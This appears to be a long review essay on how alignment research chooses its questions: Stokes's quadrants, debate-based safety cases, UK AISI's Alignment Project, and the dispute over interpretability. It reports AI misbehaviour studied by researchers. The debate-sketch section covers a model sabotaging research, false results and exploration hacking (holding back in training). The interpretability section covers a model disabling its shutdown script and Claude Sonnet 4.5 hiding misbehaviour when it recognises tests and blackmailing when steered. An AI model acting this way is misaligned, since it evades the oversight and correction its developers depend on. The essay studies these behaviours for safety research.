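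This is decent evidence that an organisation can seek use without giving up publishable science, but weaker evidence for Pasteur's quadrant. ARPA-E chose its applicants and managed them closely, so better selection or better management could explain the difference as well as the mixing of basic and applied work does. One would also expect an agency whose job is technology to produce more patents than the Office of Science. Goldstein left out projects led by the national laboratories and used the award as the unit of analysis, though several organisations can share an award. A university group might write the paper while its industrial partner files the patent, so one award could produce both without anyone doing use-inspired basic research.

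Papers and patents are also early outputs, still some way from use. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) found in *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* that startups funded by ARPA-E had a strong advantage in innovation. They did better in business than rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-technology startups.

### Where the alignment agendas fall

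*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* sorts AI safety work with a single division. It counts training on human feedback as applied research, along with "black box" evaluations, which test a model from the outside without looking at its internal workings. Agent foundations and singular learning theory go under basic research. Stokes's two questions split these groups further, though for most agendas the cell depends on what a particular team is trying to find out:

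| Research | Usual cell | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Pasteur's by aim, nearer Bohr's in practice | A present system on which the theory could fail |
| Singular learning theory | Bohr's, as statistics | Pasteur's, when a team uses it to find out how training produces unwanted behaviour |
| Interpretability | Pasteur's | Edison's, when a team only wants a detector that works |
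| Scalable oversight | Pasteur's or Edison's | Whether the team asks why a method helps the judge |
| Training on human feedback | Edison's | Pasteur's, when the team wants to explain what the training does |
| Evaluations | Edison's | Pasteur's, when the team asks what causes the behaviour |
| Catalogues of odd model behaviour | The unnamed cell | A general explanation or an application in view |

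(Interpretability researchers disagree among themselves about how much explanation they need.)

Agent foundations is the hardest area to place. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* describes it as openly concerned with safety, but unconnected to present applications and written in terms that most applied researchers can't follow. It still belongs in Pasteur's quadrant by Stokes's test, because he asked whether use guides the research and didn't require the use to come soon. MIRI's researchers chose their questions because they wanted to align AGI, so it would be odd to place their work in Bohr's quadrant.

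One argument against placing agent foundations in Pasteur's quadrant is that its intended use may be too distant to guide the research much. Pasteur could go back to a producer and see whether the next batch was any better. Agent foundations researchers have no comparable test, because nobody has built the systems that their theories are mainly about. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe and someone who enjoys puzzles about self-reference could work on the same theorem for years without any practical failure to show that it was the wrong one. For a funder, this lack of feedback probably matters more than the researcher's motive, because a sincere aim does not correct mistakes.

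Some theorists had a reason to avoid applications. In a reply to Ngo on *Defining alignment research*, one commenter compared developing a theory of agents to assembling a dangerous machine, where it is best to plug in the dangerous parts last. By the same logic, it is better to start with the parts of the theory that don't immediately help anyone build an agent. The commenter added that, with so little time, theorists may now have to make their work applicable quite soon anyway.

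Training on human feedback raises the opposite problem. Its practical use is obvious, but it is less clear whether anyone is seeking understanding. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists it under "value learning & specification", but that heading doesn't show what the researchers are trying to learn. Suppose two teams train the same model on the same human ratings, and both vary how hard the training pushes for high scores. One team stops when users complain less. The other continues into settings no company would sell, to find the point at which high predicted ratings no longer mean that people actually like the answers. The experiments may look identical for the first month, but only the second team is doing basic research, and it is more likely to learn something that still applies to the next model.

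Some alignment research plausibly falls in the unnamed cell too. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, a page from a 2025 review of the field, lists nine papers on "model psychopathology", which collect strange behaviours of language models. One is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to conclude that B is A. The reviewers call such findings vital data for theory, so perhaps these researchers have an explanation in mind and belong higher in the grid. Either way, it would be a mistake to dismiss them, since, as Ngo points out, Darwin reached the principles of evolution by studying barnacles and finches.

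Ngo rejects motive as a way to define alignment research and proposes a different grid. One axis runs from engineering, which aims to make things work, to science, which aims to understand how they work. This is close to Stokes's question about understanding. The other axis runs from average performance to the worst things a model might do. It addresses a limitation of Stokes's grid, which treats all uses alike. A team that studies neural networks in depth to build a more capable model falls in Pasteur's quadrant, even though it may be making the alignment problem worse.

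Ngo argues against defining alignment research by motive, using the example of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Ngo thinks Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone, but can't tell whether Olah is driven mostly by concern about alignment or by fascination with neural networks. Ngo worries that a definition based on motive would send grants to people who say the right things, and he thinks great breakthroughs have come mainly from intrinsic interest. One commenter replied that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects, since people usually just state them. Another thought Olah's work was approximately irrelevant to alignment and blamed his motives. But the commenter who had defended defining alignment research by motive agreed that funders should ask whether the proposed research looks useful, whatever the researcher intends.

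A researcher's honest statement of motive may not accurately describe how they chose a question. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that most AI safety researchers work on problems because they are easy, not because they are obstacles to survival. This is a sweeping accusation, and its author expects many people to disagree. But if it is true of a given project, considerations of use are not guiding that project, however much its members want AI to be safe.

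## How a practical goal selects the basic question

Almost any fact about neural networks might matter for making AI safe, so researchers have to work back from that goal to a question they can answer. Pasteur could start from a failing vat, but alignment researchers worry mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. They can choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Or they can write out the argument a developer would have to make before using a dangerous system, and look for the steps that nobody can yet support.

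### Why a safety case needs science underneath it

Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Carmakers, healthcare providers and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

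Nuclear power also shows how much knowledge such an argument uses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the designers of a new reactor to show that its core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can run a reactor that long to check, so engineers calculate the figure. They list the events that could start an accident and work out what happens if each safety system then works or fails. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, this accident damages the core once in a million years. The engineers add up the rates of all the accidents that would damage the core and estimate how uncertain the total is.

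The calculation is only as reliable as the science behind it. Physicists know how fast fuel heats up without coolant, and materials scientists know how pipes crack. The engineers understand the plant well enough to notice that one earthquake could cause all three failures at once.

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* uses the reactor to argue that nobody can write a comparable safety case for a very capable AI system. A tester might run a model 10,000 times without catching it in a lie, but has no theory for judging whether those runs resemble the occasions on which the model would lie. The paper proposes making the missing safety case the practical goal of basic research. Theorists would identify what a future safety case has to establish and choose their questions from the parts that present science cannot supply.

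Another hope behind the proposal is that a safety case would help people with very different training work together. The proposal borrows from the historian Peter Galison, who used the term "trading zone" for a place where scientific cultures cooperate while keeping their own aims and vocabulary. During the Second World War, for example, theoretical physicists and radio engineers worked together on transmitters. The physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electromagnetic theory, the engineers saw a device for turning certain inputs into certain outputs, and the government saw something it needed to win the war. Physics helped the engineers design microwave circuits, and after the war the physicists applied the engineers' habit of thinking in inputs and outputs to particle physics.

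In alignment, a safety case would play the role of the transmitter. Applied researchers would build it from evaluations and existing theory, theorists would treat its unsupported steps as research questions, and regulators would turn its standards of evidence into rules. Theorists would also learn from the regulators' demands what kind of theory to look for. They would need general principles if the argument has to hold in many settings, and a theory that applies to untested cases if it has to cover rare disasters.

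The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the wartime physicists had a mature theory to trade and alignment theorists have very little. Galison was also describing past collaborations that took place under pressure from governments at war, and the proposal acknowledges that turning his description into a plan is unorthodox. The proposal also leaves the details of a safety case for later work.

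### From a debate to a theorem

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has worked out some of those details. It takes a promising alignment method, sketches the safety case that the method might support, and marks where evidence is missing. It then tries to restate these gaps as problems in established fields and pays specialists to work on them. The team thinks that researchers without such a sketch drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on. *The Field of AI Alignment* makes a harsher version of this accusation.

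In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. They want to rule out sabotage of the research by the system, such as reporting false results. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, doing work that would take a human one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

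The developers may not be able to tell whether the paper is right, so they train the system through debate and reward each debater according to the human judge's verdict. If honest answers win, training should make the system honest. The safety case then depends on four claims, and each has a gap:

| Claim | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| The systems have learned to play the debate game about as well as possible | Evidence that neither system is holding back a winning strategy |
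| Systems that play this well rarely give wrong answers | Debate rules under which a false but tangled argument loses, and reliable human judges |
| The error rate stays low once the company uses the system | Continued training that keeps up with new kinds of question |
| A low error rate cannot lead to unacceptable harm | Evidence that a few errors can do only a little damage |

The argument applies only if no single decision can do too much harm. Let ρ be the most harm a single bad decision can do, and k the delay before developers retrain the system. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most proportional to ρk√T. The average loss per decision is therefore at most proportional to ρk/√T, and this bound is a tenth as large after 10,000 decisions as after 100. But if one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large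 that the bound is too large to be useful.

The gap about tangled arguments came from a practical failure. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and was UK AISI's chief scientist until 2026, described it in an interview that year with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She fixed one flaw in the rules after another until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long, complicated and false argument in which neither debater could find the mistake. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and could not answer when the liar asked where it was.

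Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a precise way to state this failure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a liar claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The liar divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater can use fast tests to learn that the number is not prime, but these tests do not reveal its factors, and no known method can find them on today's computers if the number is large enough. If the rules require the honest debater to pick out the false claim, a guess will be right about one time in a million.

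The research question is now whether any rules let honesty win even when neither side can find the flaw. A complexity theorist can work on that without knowing much about neural networks. According to Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, one proposed answer, prover-estimator debate, came out of work led by Jonah Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind. The prover breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability. Roughly speaking, the estimator no longer has to find the flaw. With 100 claims and one hidden error, the estimator can give every claim a 99% chance of being true. A prover who does not know where the error is cannot show that any of these numbers is wrong, and the rules are designed to make hiding the error a losing strategy. The proof relies on an idea from cryptography called computational indistinguishability, which means that no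 feasible computation can tell two things apart.

This only works if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the answer. Many arguments are unstable. For example, a conclusion that needs 100 independent steps to be right has a 37% chance of being right if each step has a 99% chance, but a 90% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance. When an argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful. UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point, such as an early misreading of the question that ruins everything after it. It wants theorists to find out whether the protocol can handle such points.

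Another gap leads to learning theory, which studies when training finds good solutions. A model might avoid a strong counterargument during training so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and it would leave the debaters worse at the game than they appear to be. Learning theorists can prove that training finds the best solution when the graph of a model's error is shaped like a single bowl, but the graphs for neural networks are far more complicated. Pfau suggests using singular learning theory to find informative changes to a model's parameters, to check whether its performance has really levelled off. Buhl and colleagues list several other ideas, but they do not know how to get a robust guarantee against exploration hacking.

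### What a solution would establish

A complete solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments would show that wrong answers are rare when both systems play the debate game as well as they can. It would leave open whether training produces such systems, whether human judges are right about the simple claims left for them to decide, and whether rare mistakes are harmless. Learning theory usually treats the remaining mistakes as random, but a sufficiently capable system might choose when to make them. Even perfect play would ensure only that answers are correct, not that they are honest, and UK AISI still lists a formal definition of honesty among its open problems.

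Pfau presents this kind of result as a compromise between testing and full proof. Tests cannot cover every case, and proving that a model always obeys its specification looks too hard, though another British programme, Safeguarded AI, aims for something closer to such a proof. The compromise combines a theorem about what happens when training goes well with evidence that it did go well.

Researchers have neither part yet, though the method has produced better questions and one partial answer. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can currently make a strong alignment argument from their sketch. In the experiments they review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this has not held for debates in which they had little or no such advantage. In 2026, after the prover-estimator paper had appeared, Irving judged that there was still no good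 solution to obfuscated arguments.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project, with just over £15 million, to get specialists working on questions like these. Its call for proposals grouped the research areas by discipline so that a complexity theorist or a cognitive scientist could go straight to the relevant questions. The project acknowledged in the call that many of the alignment questions were about debate and scalable oversight because its own team and their collaborators had concentrated on those.

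According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received grants in February 2026. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The Alignment Project offers individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with computing resources and advice from UK AISI's researchers.

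The money comes from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, from philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and from companies including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's assurance that its money does not influence which projects get grants. If Bush was right that organisations with products to run crowd out basic research, it matters that the labs pay for some of this research but let others choose the projects.

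The grants cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users and what it should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, and will check whether this can be used to steer training towards aligned behaviour. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. None of these three projects directly addresses a gap in the debate sketch, so the sketch cannot have been the only basis for choosing the questions.

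The grants are too recent to judge by their results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round was due to open in summer 2026. But by August, the Alignment Project had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely that year, though UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

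Some of the people behind the method had also left the alignment team. In June, Irving, Pfau and others from the team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, to found Resolution, first announced as Sequent. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, but $52 million of that depends on Resolution meeting conditions on hiring and computing needs. The remaining $108 million is about three times the size of the Alignment Project. Irving described the work at UK AISI as a bet on building up the field, whereas Resolution is betting more on automated research.

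### Where the method can go wrong

Breaking an argument into parts helps only if the whole argument is sound. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think alignment researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and pre-release tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Many alignment safety cases start from a finished model and claim that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. The York researchers warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document is merely used to approve a decision the developer has already made.

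This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch's main evidence would come from how developers trained the system. But the sketch starts with a model that has already gone through its initial training on text. By the York researchers' standard, the argument should also cover the decisions made during that initial training.

Debate may also be the wrong method. One commenter on UK AISI's agenda did not expect it to work, but was glad that thinking about it had led to problems worth solving anyway. Pfau similarly hopes that the same problems would still be important if another method of oversight replaced debate. This is convincing for exploration hacking, since a model that holds back can undermine any kind of training. Irving says that obfuscated arguments could also defeat any method in which AI systems help people supervise AI. The claim is less convincing for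 theorems about a particular set of debate rules, which the commenter considered the part of the agenda most tied to debate.

Sometimes the decomposition just moves the difficulty into an assumption. The sketch depends on people rewarding correct answers reliably enough, and the commenter doubted that anyone could state this assumption precisely before solving most of alignment. If you model people in enough detail, all their errors look systematic. UK AISI's side replied that theorists could assume only that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions, and then look for debate rules that report uncertainty whenever errors on such a fraction could change the answer. They admitted that this is still a big assumption about people. It gives theorists something to work on, but only experiments with people can show whether it is true.

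Buhl and colleagues defend their exploration guarantees in a similar way. They argue that showing a model is not giving up reward is hard, but at least clearer as a problem than showing it is not scheming, because nobody has defined scheming well.

A specialist might also solve the restated problem without making any AI system safer, for example by proving a theorem about stable debates even if hardly any real debates are stable. UK AISI therefore wants experiments alongside the theory, to measure how much small disturbances change a debate's outcome and to test whether obfuscated arguments occur when AI systems debate. Irving says that debates between today's models break down after a few turns, so these models may be too weak for a fair test.

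It is also unclear how independently the specialists can work. UK AISI's agenda described most of its open questions as modular, so that people could solve them without understanding the whole safety case. A year later, some of the same researchers cited the interaction between fields as a main reason for founding Resolution. They pointed out that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the game's safe outcomes, so the theorist who designs the rules needs to know what the learning theorists have found. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that share ideas only every six months would have very few exchanges before then.

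The restatement may need to change as the work goes on. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, expects definitions and solutions to develop together, and impossibility proofs to show that some problems need reformulating. Irving counts obstacles as results too, and notes that complexity theorists celebrate the known barriers to settling P versus NP, their field's most famous open question. So a specialist who proved that no debate rules can defeat obfuscated arguments would have earned the grant. But somebody would then have to either find another way to support the claim in the safety case or tell developers that debate cannot support it.

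## Interpretability as a test case: full explanation, quick results or both

UK AISI's theorists take their research questions from gaps in an unfinished safety case. Many interpretability researchers instead start from a proxy task on today's models. Others want to explain neural networks completely, because they doubt that anything less will keep working on more capable models. These two groups of interpretability researchers have argued in public since December 2025. Both care about safety and study the same kind of system, so their argument is a good test of whether Stokes's categories help anyone decide what to do.

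The field had no settled standard for choosing goals or judging success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) listed how to do both among the questions that still needed better answers.

### Reading a network's internal numbers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the proxy-task and full-explanation approaches among six orientations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each layer. Researchers can read every number, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things and so has no clear meaning on its own.

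A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break the activations into meaningful parts. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, perhaps 100,000, and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them, perhaps 50. If a pattern appears whenever the text is about tax law and rarely otherwise, researchers take it to represent tax law. They grade the autoencoder by how few patterns it uses and by how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

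A steering vector is a cruder tool that needs no dictionary and hardly any data. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a story is real or made up, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They can then add or subtract this difference while the model does another task and see how its behaviour changes.

### The case for explaining everything

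The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer whole networks, using the numbers that training produced to work out the procedures each network follows. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks this understanding would help most when behaviour alone can't show what is going on, for example when a scheming model and an honest one give the same answers. Similarly, a programmer hunting for a bug learns little from each attempt at printing a few values, but may notice at once that several assumptions were wrong after opening a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs.

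Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Developers can judge which changes would break an alignment method only if they know why it works, not just that it works.

Gao's evidence of progress concerns circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. A well-known 2022 paper explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, and the paper did not cover the network's other main type of component. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly the same complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group trains new models that are easier to interpret, which makes the comparison less impressive, though Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. He also reports that every existing method scores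 zero on the strictest tests of an explanation devised so far. He takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

One commenter thought the goal was impossible because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. Looking up one answer at a time would not solve this, because hidden structure elsewhere in the network might make the answer wrong. The ambitious researchers could settle for explanations that are much more reliable than today's, but the commenter saw little reason to call that ambitious. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

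Paul Christiano made a more specific bet on full explanation in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he wants a backup. ARC would explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the predictions to train it better. His standard for an explanation is strict enough that somebody who understood OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could analyse the network to estimate how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, without running it and counting the correct answers.

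Christiano is confident that such explanations exist, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprising regularities. He is less confident that people can find them for neural networks. Training finds complicated behaviour automatically, and ARC hopes a similar search could find the explanations, as long as explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than producing it. He puts the odds of that below one half. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

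ARC's questions are among the most fundamental about computation, but Christiano chose them for a practical reason, in case existing methods fall short. By Stokes's test, the ambitious side therefore belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, as do its critics.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to share the ambitious aim, but it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had spent the past year moving away from it. Progress on reverse-engineering had disappointed the team, and models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested.

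A project in the new style starts with a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. The researchers then choose a proxy task, such as suppressing this behaviour in a current model. They try the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, changing the prompt and adding a steering vector, and develop new methods only if those fail.

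The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince you that you had got closer to the goal. Even a good proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss any lie that the model planned more carefully. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

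Its study of models that resist shutdown shows how quick this can be. A model solving maths problems learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's own models, and concluded that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they investigated no further because this simple method had worked.

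The team also allows projects that start from curiosity, but says researchers should pick a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, set a time limit in advance, and then look for an objective test of whatever they found. The team aims for a clear signal within two weeks, or longer where experiments are slow. If a project has no proxy task by then, the team recommends extending it once at most.

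One such project compared a model before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The two versions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model went back to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the original model could already backtrack and that training had mostly taught it when to do so. To check, they let the original model write and used the trained one only to signal when to backtrack. This combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The researchers built the hybrid only to test their explanation, which is why the team thinks proxy tasks can be about understanding as much as about use.

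### What sparse autoencoders could and could not do

Much of the team's evidence for proxy tasks comes from its extensive work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It found designs that scored better on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction, but nobody knew how useful the improvements were. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but it was much less clear what you could do with an autoencoder that lost, say, 10% of the model's performance that you couldn't do with one that lost 20%.

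The team learned more from practical tests. Classifiers built on an autoencoder's patterns mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better, although the team had expected them to because each pattern was supposed to have a clear meaning. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget selected information. Another group found them better at detecting personal information, except when all the data were in English. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which plain prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model.

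Autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying false answers came across patterns that showed whether a model could recall any facts about the subject of a question. When they steered the model with these patterns, it made up answers about unfamiliar subjects, or responded to easy questions by stating that it didn't know. Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders help with open-ended discovery but seldom beat simpler tools once researchers know what they want to study. It moved effort elsewhere because it thought the field was putting too much effort into autoencoders.

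This is good evidence against judging autoencoders by sparsity and reconstruction. It is weaker evidence against basic research, because sparsity and reconstruction were also proxies. Researchers used them to represent understanding and kept improving the scores without checking what the scores meant. People who had spent the same months studying what the patterns did might have doubted the scores earlier. Gao's measures carry a similar risk, since they test an explanation against a network's internal workings rather than a practical problem. The team would also judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks.

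### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Google DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. According to the team, the misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind emphasises that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, that autoencoders did not beat it, and that the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete.

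Other accounts of the same tests, which Anthropic described in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, are less dramatic. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour went up in some cases, but that the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* also reports that misaligned responses sometimes increased. The 8% is therefore best read as the result of particular tests under a particular intervention, not as an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

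The choice of intervention matters because several other steering vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail. A vector that brings out blackmail may show what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it, but it may also contain something that pushes the model towards bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but says researchers have to check for it. The autoencoders also contributed something. Hua reports that Anthropic's researchers saw autoencoder patterns related to testing become more active over the later stages of training, and that they steered with these patterns as well as with pairs of prompts.

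The audit is also an odd example of starting from a proxy task, because Lindsey's team didn't start from one. Google DeepMind itself explains that the work began when the researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed people more. Lindsey usually takes an interesting question, tries many things and follows his curiosity until he has worked out what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for checking the result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

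In another project he supervised, researchers led by Christina Lu tried to work out what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. They spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to this character. After that, they had something to test, such as whether holding the model to this direction made it harder to trick into breaking its rules. If they had needed a proxy task from the beginning, the project might have produced nothing.

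Google DeepMind attributes Lindsey's success partly to good judgement and partly to his position. His team is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, so almost any exploration may turn up something interesting. Most researchers don't have that advantage, and stricter rules may well suit them better. But the best-known success of pragmatic interpretability came from a team that didn't need those rules, so it isn't evidence that the rules work.

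### Three position papers

In 2026 the argument moved into position papers, which recommend what a field should do. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* (2026), from the machine learning conference ICML, applies Stokes's ideas directly. It compares the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious researchers with the older one between applied and basic science, and recommends that researchers choose practical problems but try to understand the underlying phenomena deeply. Ideally, their solutions would carry over to new situations, and they would know where those solutions should and shouldn't work.

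Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They ask how precisely a paper specifies an action and how well anyone has tested that action. They think the field mainly lacks such criteria, not methods. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues still defend exploratory work. For example, one early account of how language models store knowledge gave no practical advice, but it led other researchers to methods for editing that knowledge.

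Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that researchers should decide what an explanation is for before inventing methods, but have done the reverse. The team used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what they were trying to explain, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough, because the team agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and an error rate of about one in eight could badly distort a figure as low as 11%. Their survey also supports the argument, though it covered only 34 researchers and practitioners. More than three-quarters said that explanations had helped at least moderately, but 44% did not know how to check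 an explanation's quality.

The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues use "foundations" to mean clear purposes, definitions and tests, and they exempt research on a model's internals that mainly aims at scientific understanding. Like Orgad and colleagues, they want explanations that people can act on. The two groups disagree about whether practical success can come before the definitions. Orgad and colleagues treat a working application as evidence that a finding is real. Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt that more methods will eventually produce agreement. Deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it, but its researchers could see accuracy rise, and Moshkovitz and colleagues think explainability has no comparably clear sign of progress. A proxy task is meant to provide such a sign for an individual project.

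None of this settles how far researchers should go on explaining. The positions differ most over what to do once a cheap fix has worked:

| Position | What counts as success | What it implies once a cheap fix works |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | An explanation that passes ever stricter tests | Keep going, because nobody knows when the fix will fail |
| Google DeepMind | Progress on a task that stands in for a safety goal | Stop, or take the next problem |
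| *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* | A solution plus an understanding of the phenomenon | Find out where the fix should and shouldn't work |
| Orgad and colleagues | A tested action outside interpretability | Require any new method to beat it |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | An explanation that meets a stated purpose | Ask whether it gives the people concerned the explanation they need |

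### Ngo's objection

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo argued that asking how a project will have an impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He thought it was nearly impossible to say in advance how the greatest breakthroughs will help. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

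The Google DeepMind team had already granted in its post that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but the team thinks some part of the field should do it. It expects too many people to choose such work anyway, because researchers enjoy it. It thinks the hard part is knowing which ideas to persevere with. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that nearly all progress in the world is incremental, and that many people think such progress can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the problem.

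Ngo then clarified that he did not think everyone would die unless somebody first worked out a deep theory of intelligence. He wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before they had to rely on it. He counted ambitious interpretability as such work. He feared that the pragmatic version would at best be engineering, and might drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and lab leaders. Politics has already affected how people describe interpretability, though in the opposite direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* criticises the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for falsely claiming in 2023 that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, a claim that people then used to lobby against AI regulation.

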